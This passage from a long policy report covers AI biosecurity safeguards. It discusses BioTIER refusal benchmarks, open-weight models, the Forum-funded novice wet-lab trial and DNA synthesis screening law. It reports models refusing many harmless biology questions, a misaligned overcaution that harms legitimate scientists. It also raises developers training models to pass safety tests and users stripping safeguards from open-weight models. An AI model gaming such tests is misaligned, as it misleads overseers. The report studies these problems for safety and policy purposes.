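| DeepSeek | No | Below 30% | Not repeated |
| Moonshot | No | Below 30% | Not repeated |
| Mistral | No | About 10% | Not repeated |

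Forum membership is a poor predictor of these results. xAI, which was not a member, did better than OpenAI and Google in the first run, and the members' best scores ranged from below 30% to above 96%. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta because its Llama 3.3 70B was an older model.

Some of the variation would make sense if developers put stronger safeguards on more capable models. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%, because the company concentrates its strongest protections on its most capable models. Google had reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the company's main threshold for dangerous help, but added precautionary safeguards anyway. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.5's score, because OpenAI had rated that model as high capability in biology. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 66% of the restricted prompts, according to SecureBio.

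A company might also disagree with SecureBio about dual-use research. A model that refused all 249 catastrophe prompts and answered every dual-use one would score 63% on the full set of 398. Such a disagreement could explain much of GPT-5.6 Sol's result, but it can't fully explain GPT-5.5's score of 52.3% in July. To score that low, GPT-5.5 must have answered at least 41 of the catastrophe prompts on average.

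Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best refusal score, answered only 76.3%, and its mistakes were concentrated in questions close to dangerous subjects. Verifying users would help with the dual-use tier, but Marshall and colleagues found that nobody had systematically deployed checks based on institutional affiliation for AI biosecurity. The Forum had listed identity checks as experimental a year earlier.

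The researchers also found a gap that nearly all the models shared. On one catastrophe theme, which they left unnamed for safety, most models answered every prompt. That theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the restricted prompts that the four best models wrongly answered. Companies that train and filter their models in similar ways may end up with the same weakness, and they would not find it by comparing their models only with one another's.

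### Changes after release

Companies publish most of their evidence about safeguards when they launch a model, but they keep adjusting the safeguards afterwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by 28 percentage points between the two runs, apparently because Google added or tightened a filter outside the model. Its score on harmless prompts hardly changed, so the improvement had little effect on ordinary users.

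SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), published on 12 November, reports two further changes. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of restricted prompts in early October but only about 80% a month later. Over one week, the share of harmless prompts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while its refusal score stayed near 99%. Both changes came from filters outside the models. Anthropic had said it was working to reduce false alarms.

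The change to Opus 5.5 is an improvement, but the model still refused more than two in five of the questions that SecureBio thinks anyone should be able to ask, which is a serious drawback for biologists. Grok's decline matters because anyone relying on its October score would have overestimated its protection in November. Most other models were steady over the month, but nobody can tell from a launch report which models will change.

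### Models that anyone can download

A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and alter it. The developer can't monitor prompts, check users' identities or add filters when the model runs on other people's computers. Refusal training remains part of the released model, but the Forum's taxonomy warns that it may be less robust in open-weight models because users can train them further.

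In SecureBio's 2026 paper *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had the highest refusal rate of the open-weight models, at 47.1% of the restricted prompts. Only ten of the 398 restricted prompts were reliably refused by every model tested. Strict refusals by one company therefore do little to stop someone who can use another model of similar ability. The paper estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones.

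Newer open-weight models may be more cautious. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. But these figures are averages across several categories of harm, so they don't show how Beam handles biology and aren't comparable with the BioTIER scores.

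Data filtering is the most promising technical safeguard for these models, because the protection doesn't depend on controlling how people use them. *Deep Ignorance (2025)* describes language models trained without material related to biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% of the training computation and left unrelated abilities largely intact. When the researchers tried to teach the models the missing material, filtering held up more than ten times as well as safeguards added after training. But the models had 6.9 billion parameters, while Beam has about 500 billion, so the result isn't certain to apply at the frontier.

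Filtering training data can also work for biological tools. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models (2026)* reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at viral proteins without harming their performance on others. The effect was stronger in larger models. However, protecting open-weight models is still an unsolved problem, according to the study, and the Forum warns that further training may partly restore what developers filtered out.

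Much biological data is also public. Guerra, a RAND researcher quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), proposed tiered access, which would let legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. This might keep dangerous data out of new models, but it would slow some research and wouldn't remove copies people already have.

The Forum accepted in 2025 that safeguards on its members' models may eventually become obsolete if other developers release equally capable models without them. This is the strongest argument for its fifth category, since a cloud lab can check an order no matter which model the customer used.

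### Would minimum standards change conduct?

The taxonomy probably helped companies compare measures and gave newer developers a place to start. But there is little evidence that it changed what members did. They had already adopted the two safeguards they all agreed on, and a year later their models still behaved very differently. Gemini's improvement shows that a member can change quickly, but nothing links that change to the Forum.

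The companies can reasonably reply that, as the Forum warned, techniques that look promising today may soon give way to others, and that a binding list written for chatbots in 2025 would have missed much of what agents need. Refusals are only one safeguard. The Forum notes that monitoring can sometimes replace them, because a refusal may lead a malicious user to try less visible approaches. A company might therefore answer a borderline question and monitor the account, but BioTIER would count this as a failure.

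This is a good argument against prescribing techniques, but a weaker one against requiring results. A standard could, for example, require a model to refuse 95% of catastrophe prompts and answer 95% of harmless ones, with new tests every month. Companies could choose their own methods and replace them as better ones appeared. The harmless prompts would stop a company from passing by refusing everything. None of the 52 models reached 95% on both of BioTIER's published scores, so developers would probably need time to comply.

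Marshall and colleagues want frontier developers to adopt a shared minimum of this kind, but they recognise that if every company follows the same definition of danger, every company may overlook the same thing. Developers could also train their models to pass the test, so the researchers withheld some prompts to detect such training and recommend regular revisions. The tests would become outdated, but updating them would not require reopening the question of whether companies must pass. Developers would have to test open-weight models before release, including by attempting to remove the safeguards, because they can't fix the copies afterwards.

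## Research grants and the laboratory trial with novices, 2023 to 2026

How strong a model's safeguards need to be depends on how much the model would help an attacker, which only research with people can measure directly. The Forum has supported outside research through the AI Safety Fund, which it now runs, and by helping to pay for a laboratory trial with 153 novices, the largest of its kind.

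### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the Fund amounts to more than $10 million, and its philanthropic donors include Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the Fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over. Company representatives oversee the Forum, so the change brought the money closer to the firms whose models the grantees study.

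The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in April 2024, to researchers it had approached. The grants were for evaluations, red-teaming and benchmarks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Fund paid only for research on deployed versions of models, so these grants couldn't produce a warning before a model's release.

The second round was an open competition. The call for biosecurity and cybersecurity projects, which fundsforNGOs reposted, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for research lasting up to a year. Academic laboratories, non-profits, independent researchers and some companies could apply. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 winners, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who shared over $5 million for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and other subjects. The Forum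 said the review was rigorous but didn't identify the reviewers.

Judging by their titles and the organisations involved, four of the 11 projects concern biology:

- The California Institute of Technology is working on AI that detects protein-mimicking biological threats.
- Faculty AI is automating red-teaming for biosecurity risks.
- FutureHouse is writing benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design.
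- SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

The Forum did not disclose the amount of any of the four grants. If all four fell within the advertised range, they totaled between $1.4 million and $2.4 million. The Fund had already backed two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and the bacterial framework by Ackerman and colleagues. The Forum gave their sizes, 322 questions and about 1,000 prompts respectively, but not what it had paid for them.

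Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports on the first round of a British government programme that funds research on making AI systems safer and more predictable. The average grant was £450,000, not far from the Fund's second-round average of a little over $450,000, but the British institute gave out well over twice the Fund's entire size in that one round. The British grants weren't specifically for biology, so the Fund may matter more in its own field than the comparison suggests.

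The Fund's terms also limited what it could pay for. According to METR, whose account comes from one of the trial's leaders, the laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. That cost is over three times the largest grant offered in the biosecurity call.

### Who paid for the trial and who shaped it

Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The resulting paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), lists three funders: the Forum, the pandemic-prevention non-profit Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation, which also donates to the AI Safety Fund. It doesn't list how much each gave. The Forum's contribution was apparently separate from the Fund.

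The funders advised on aspects of the design but had no authority over it or over how the team carried it out. The Forum did, however, have a part in the decision to publish, through a ten-member advisory board that assessed the ethical risks of publication and authorised it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board, and the Forum's was evidently Meserole, its executive director. In June 2025 the Forum had said publicly that an "independent advisory board" would review the results and determine whether and when to release them, but the board was not fully independent of the Forum because it included the Forum's representative.

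The companies' involvement also went beyond contributing money to a fund. Hong and colleagues thank 15 employees of the six member companies and two Forum staff for help with the study's design and operations, though none of the company employees is an author. Some contact was probably unavoidable, because the trial used the companies' models without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges.

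### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

Participants counted as novices if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Since they were not necessarily beginners at biology, they were closer to OpenAI's "novice" with some relevant background than to Microsoft's low-skilled actor.

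For the internet group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. This roughly recreated the internet before chatbots, the kind of fixed baseline that OpenAI and Anthropic had written into their thresholds. The trial showed that testers can create such a baseline. In the exit survey, only four of the 76 admitted occasionally using AI for help.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus. The researchers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring a quantity of RNA. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but no protocols. They had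 to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

### Nine people out of 153

The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table converts the percentages for each task into numbers of people. The P-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to AI if AI made no difference. The researchers counted a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

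| Task | Internet and AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | **4 (5.2%)** | **5 (6.6%)** | **0.759** |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 0.192 |
| Measuring liquids | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 0.329 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 0.290 |

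Nine successes are too few to settle much. The AI group would have been ahead if two more of its members had succeeded. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to reach significance on the trial's own test. Even 12, a success rate more than twice as high, would not have been enough. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI greatly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

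The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 people against 31. At those rates, groups of about 75 would have been enough. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different sizes of effect are. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI was 1.42 times the rate without it. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than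 a planned one. The estimated ratio is still the most informative figure in the paper, because its interval makes a fivefold effect on these tasks very unlikely but leaves a doubling possible.

There were other signs of a modest benefit. Participants with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and their group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. The stage results are weaker evidence than they appear because the stages aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth stage of a task has also passed the first three.

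A company couldn't easily have used this result to decide whether a model had crossed the shared threshold, because the Forum's members had never defined "significant" uplift. If they had defined it as a doubling, the trial would have been too small to show whether the models provided that much.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. For the AI group, the forecast amounted to about 21 people, but four completed the tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters came closest, with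 8% and 16%. The samples were too small to establish firmly that one group forecasts better than another.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 did not change it.

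This seems about right for such an uncertain result. It was a surprise, but it concerned one route to an outbreak and one generation of models. The forecasters said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. They didn't expect this soon, and their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

### Why novices did so much better at a computer

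Eight days after the date on Hong and colleagues' paper, Zhang and colleagues published a study with a very different result. They gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

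The results don't contradict each other. A model can often supply the answer that completes a computer task, but in a laboratory the person still has to carry out the procedure without contaminating the cells or misjudging what they see. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because they could watch someone do the work.

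The two studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on the problems, while Active Site's main measure counted only participants who completed all three core tasks. The internet group in the laboratory also had eight weeks to search for information that a model might have given them on the first day. The figure of 4.16 therefore doesn't mean that AI makes a novice four times as likely to build a weapon.

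But the split between digital and physical work doesn't explain everything. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the AI group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at whether participants chose the right pieces and the right method of joining them, a part of the DNA task that could be done entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people had requested the correct materials, but the notebooks showed that many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

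Twelve of the 77 completed the task. The success rate at the hands-on stage is 21% if measured against 56 people, which looks like a serious lack of laboratory skill, but 41% if measured against 29. AI models had often given bad advice on problems where one would expect them to be useful.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. That prediction is plausible, but participants who chose the wrong pieces might have failed at the next stage anyway. Good advice was also available elsewhere, since 14 people in the internet group completed the same task without AI.

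SecureBio scientists have also argued that inexperience offers little protection. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) states that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this view. More than half of the internet group kept cells alive through three rounds of growth, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor. But only five of its 76 members completed the whole core, even with a laboratory and materials provided.

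### The models and people the trial leaves out

The trial covered models available in the summer of 2025. At the start, participants could use several OpenAI models (including o3 and GPT-4.5), Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models. They got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The trial did not cover agents that operate biological tools for the user, or any model released since then, including Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

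No laboratory trial of similar size has replaced the trial with novices. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites newer work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. That is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show how many novices could follow the guidance.

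The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that technology companies were rushing to reduce the danger of AI-assisted bioterrorism. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, summarised the report for Semafor and quoted an AI safety expert warning of "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", a reference to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that proved unexpectedly good at finding software flaws. Biological risk is harder to assess than cyber risk, and the trial shows one reason why. A tester can try an attack on a copy of a program in an afternoon, but cells take weeks to grow, and nobody can ethically test the final step.

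The main practical obstacle is that such trials are slow. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. METR proposes running trials about twice a year, each with several models, and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every release. If a serious problem were found after release, the company would then strengthen the model's safeguards. METR notes that this only works if the company can still change them, which rules out open-weight models.

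Money shouldn't be the obstacle to running more trials. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Two such trials a year would cost $3.8 million, which is more than the Forum's 2025 revenue of $3 million but about $630,000 per company if split among six. METR thinks people who can run such trials are scarcer than money.

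Repeating the trial with newer models would still only show whether they help novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a critique of how people interpreted the result, argues that help to experts matters more and will come first. This may well be right, because a trained scientist can ask better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. Help to experts is also where Anthropic's strongest models now raise the most concern. But expert trials are harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is difficult to define when the task is to design something new without creating a danger.

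### Does industry money compromise the research?

The companies had an obvious interest in the trial finding a small effect, and it found no significant effect. That is a good reason to examine what safeguards the trial had against outside influence, though it doesn't show that anyone influenced the result.

The first protection was preregistration. Before the participants started, the researchers publicly recorded what they would measure and which result would count as the main one, so they couldn't later replace a disappointing measure with a more flattering one. For example, the cell culture result came close to significance, and it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. Researchers who wanted to show that AI was dangerous might have been tempted to lead with it. Preregistration equally constrains researchers who want to show that AI is safe.

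The second was blinding. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed them together, so the scientists who assessed them didn't know which group each came from. The statisticians didn't know either. This matters because the researchers changed some rules along the way, which would look suspicious if they had known which group the changes would help. They switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers. After the sessions had ended, they also cut the standard for virus production to a fifth, because participants had received too little DNA to meet the original one. They made these changes before finding out who was in which group, and disclosed them in the paper. The participants couldn't be blinded, since they knew whether they had AI.

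The researchers also published their code and analysis plan, so outsiders can check the calculations. SecureBio's reanalysis of the notebooks challenged the interpretation, but SecureBio was not fully independent. It receives money from the AI Safety Fund and tests models for OpenAI, and some of its staff helped with the original trial. In a field this small, it is hard to find experts with no connection to the companies.

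Publishing a null result, one that shows no significant effect, is weaker evidence of integrity here than it usually is, because the result suited the sponsors. Sponsors tend to want a positive finding and may bury anything else. Publishing a trial that showed a member's current model greatly helps novices would be a harder test. The advisory board could then have a legitimate reason to withhold details, and a funder's representative would take part in the decision. Because this trial was preregistered and the Forum had announced it, outsiders would at least have noticed if no results ever appeared.

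None of these protections covers the choice of question. Before anyone registers a plan, funders and company staff who advise on the design can shape the answer by influencing whether a trial studies novices or experts, which models it includes and how long it lasts. A trial that is too small also tends to miss real effects. There is no sign that the companies wanted a small trial. The team based its numbers on pilot work, and forecasts show that most experts also expected many more people to succeed than did.

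A future trial could address most of the remaining problems with three small changes. The funders could give up their seats on the board that authorises publication. If the board withheld a result, it could say so publicly and name the companies that had seen it. Each company could also announce beforehand what result would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, which would make an unwelcome result much harder to explain away.

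## The chief executives' call for mandatory screening of DNA orders, June 2026

On 3 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers, scientists and former officials in asking Congress to require companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders. These companies are an obvious source for someone trying to build a dangerous virus, who would not be given the DNA by researchers, as the novices in the Active Site trial were. The Forum had listed such screening among its safeguards a year earlier.

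### How screening works

A customer orders synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want, usually online. Software compares the sequence with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders match nothing and go ahead. A specialist has to review any match, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones.

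The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason for the order. A vaccine laboratory may need part of a dangerous virus, but an order for the same sequence can be alarming when it comes from another customer.

Some laboratories make their own DNA with a benchtop synthesiser. No DNA supplier sees those sequences, so the synthesiser's manufacturer has to build screening into the machine, or at least find out who is buying it.

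Biosecurity specialists call DNA synthesis a chokepoint because many plans to misuse biology would need synthesized DNA to turn information into physical material. An AI model can explain a procedure but can't supply the DNA. Screening can still work after a model's safeguards have failed, because a supplier can refuse an order without knowing whether the customer got the idea from a textbook, a chatbot or a model running on their own computer.

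### From a voluntary scheme to conditions on grants

In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be misused. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software that suppliers could choose to use (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). In 2009, DNA companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol for checking sequences and customers.

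The federal government at first only gave advice. The health department's voluntary guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises, recommends that suppliers verify the legitimacy of anyone receiving a sequence of concern, that everyone involved keep records of the transfer, and that makers of benchtop machines check sequences before the machines produce them.

In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed its rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers attested to their own compliance. *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* lists the requirements, including screening orders and customers, reporting suspicious orders to the FBI and keeping records.

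The framework rested on an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. In May, he gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The replacement took 18 months. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken suppliers' incentive to invest in screening. The group wanted Congress to write the requirement into law.

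### Why coverage stayed incomplete

Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a supplier that skips it can be cheaper and faster. The White House has since acknowledged that responsible firms had to compete with others that skipped safeguards, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Conditions on grants reduce this disadvantage but can't remove it, because they don't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to such customers has little reason to screen.

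Partial coverage also protects less than the percentage suggests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen perfectly and the rest don't screen at all. A malicious buyer who picks a supplier at random has a one in five chance of avoiding the check, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid it every time.

Sentinel Bio, the non-profit that helped pay for the laboratory trial, has set goals for 2030 that take account of this, listed in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026). More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Outsiders should find it hard to tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. Legitimate customers should still be able to get DNA cheaply and easily. Since these are goals for 2030, the industry presumably fell well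 short of at least some of them in 2026.

### What the letter asked for

Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the June letter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei urge Congress to guard against AI-enabled bioweapons*, described the foundation as conservative-leaning and the institute as nonpartisan. The letter appeared late on the evening of 3 June, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The Forum did not produce the letter, and nobody signed it on the Forum's behalf.

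FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the full text and list of signatories. The signatories wanted US law to require suppliers to check orders for sequences of concern and verify that customers are legitimate before shipping. They wanted the same checks for synthesis machines. Suppliers would also have to record orders and sequence data.

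The request for records deals with a weakness in screening. Someone might split a dangerous sequence into orders that each look harmless, and checking any single order would not reveal the plan. With records, investigators could trace the pieces to their source afterwards. The signatories also argued that the possibility of being traced would deter some people from trying.

The chief executives asked Congress to act in its current session and applauded "the legislative efforts currently underway", without naming a bill. They also encouraged states to consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines to avoid a patchwork of conflicting laws. State laws might still conflict, since legislatures rarely pass identical texts, but at least some suppliers would be required to screen orders if Congress did nothing.

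The signatories cited AI systems' lead over expert virologists on laboratory questions, but called the evidence on present dangers "genuinely mixed", a fair description given the trial with novices. They based their case on the direction of AI progress, and added that support for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI.

### Who signed

More than 100 people signed the letter, including Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Senior leaders from five of the Forum's six members therefore signed, but nobody from Amazon did. The letter was a statement by individuals and did not commit their companies to lobby for a law.

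The chief executives of the DNA companies Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies and Ribbon Bio signed, as did James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity policy at Twist and chairs the board of the gene synthesis consortium. David Baker also signed. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis and runs an institute that designs proteins.

Several signatories are known for criticising the AI industry. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for the technology, and Tristan Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harms caused by technology companies. Ben Brooks, another signatory, wrote of "unusual bedfellows" and hoped the letter would help spur progress in Congress, according to Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

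### The Senate bill

On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill that would do most of what the chief executives asked for, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) traces the bill partly to advice from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Three large DNA companies, Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, had endorsed it by the time Cotton's office announced it.

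The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to buyers in the United States, and anyone who makes or resells synthesis machines for that market. Suppliers would have to screen for every sequence on a government list and verify each customer's identity and legitimacy.

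The rules would also apply to foreign suppliers with American customers. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that requirements for access to the US market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that never sells to Americans could ignore the law.

The bill has two provisions that a voluntary scheme would struggle to match. The first is a shared system for detecting a sequence whose order has been split across several companies, which no supplier can do alone. Suppliers would submit information about potentially dangerous orders to the system in a form that protects customers' privacy. The second is independent checking by auditors, who would examine how suppliers had handled orders and customers, and by testers, who would try at random intervals to get dangerous orders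 past the suppliers.

A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem. After that, the attorney general could sue, and a court could stop the violation or award damages of up to $750,000 against a company or $500,000 against an individual.

The sponsors also tried to limit the burden on science. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and wouldn't have to check who was buying clearly harmless products. The department would have to review its rules at least every two years, and could provisionally add newly discovered dangers to the list without waiting for the full procedure. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed the bill and noted that many leading American firms already met its standards.

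The main difference from the letter is that the bill doesn't explicitly require suppliers to keep records, though a supplier without them would struggle to pass an audit. The bill contains no rules for AI models.

### What happened after the letter

The letter's clearest effect was to prompt Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, to write to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, on 24 June. Ossoff quoted the executives' warning that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode" (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). He noted that more than 400 days had passed since the order to replace the 2024 framework, and asked for its status by 17 July.

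Ossoff also asked whether the government should regulate the use of AI in biology and whether the country might need a new agency with authority over AI. The executives had not raised either question.

In July, the House passed a bill on voluntary screening (Congressional Record, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, 2026). Under the bill, NIST would study how to make screening more accurate and bring suppliers, universities and others together to agree on best practices, with up to $5 million a year for five years. In a short debate on 20 July, Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, told members that the bill "does not create a new regulatory regime". Neither Babin nor the bill's Democratic sponsor, Andrea Salinas, mentioned the executives' letter.

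The House Science Committee's *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026) lists three witnesses for a September hearing, from the American Enterprise Institute, the Hoover Institution and Johns Hopkins. None represented an AI company or a DNA supplier. By then the House had its own bill on the security of DNA synthesis, H.R. 10197, introduced on 31 August. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) records that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

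The White House finally issued its new policy on 5 November. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers, which must use screening software that NIST has verified. NIST will also test suppliers, so certification no longer relies only on what they report. Benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The table compares the policy, as NTI describes it, with the letter and the Senate bill.

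| | Executives' letter | Senate bill | White House policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers covered | All in the United States | All that sell to US buyers | Those that sell to federally funded researchers |
| Orders | Check for sequences of concern | Check against a government list | Check every order of 50 or more nucleotides |
| Customers | Verify legitimacy | Verify identity and legitimacy | Verify customers and report flagged orders |
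| Records | Keep orders and sequence data | No explicit duty | Keep for at least eight years |
| Synthesis machines | Covered | Covered | Covered, with controls inside the machine |
| Penalties | None specified | Up to $750,000 | Loss of funding, and up to five years' exclusion |
| Status in December 2026 | Not yet met in law | In committee | In phases until October 2027 |

The order to write this policy dates from May 2025, before the letter. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* pointed out that the same order called for a strategy to extend screening beyond federally funded research. Hopkins attributes the political momentum to security concerns shared by both parties, the DNA industry's support for legal requirements, and incidents that drew attention to biosecurity. The letter may have added to the pressure on an office that was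 already ten months late with the policy, but no public evidence shows that it changed the policy's content or timing.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarised reactions that *Science* had gathered. Drew Endy of Stanford, who had signed the letter, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, another signatory, regretted that the policy covers only federally funded researchers and hoped it would lead suppliers to screen everyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who had testified at the September hearing, noted that the policy applies only to new synthesis machines, while many older ones remain in use.

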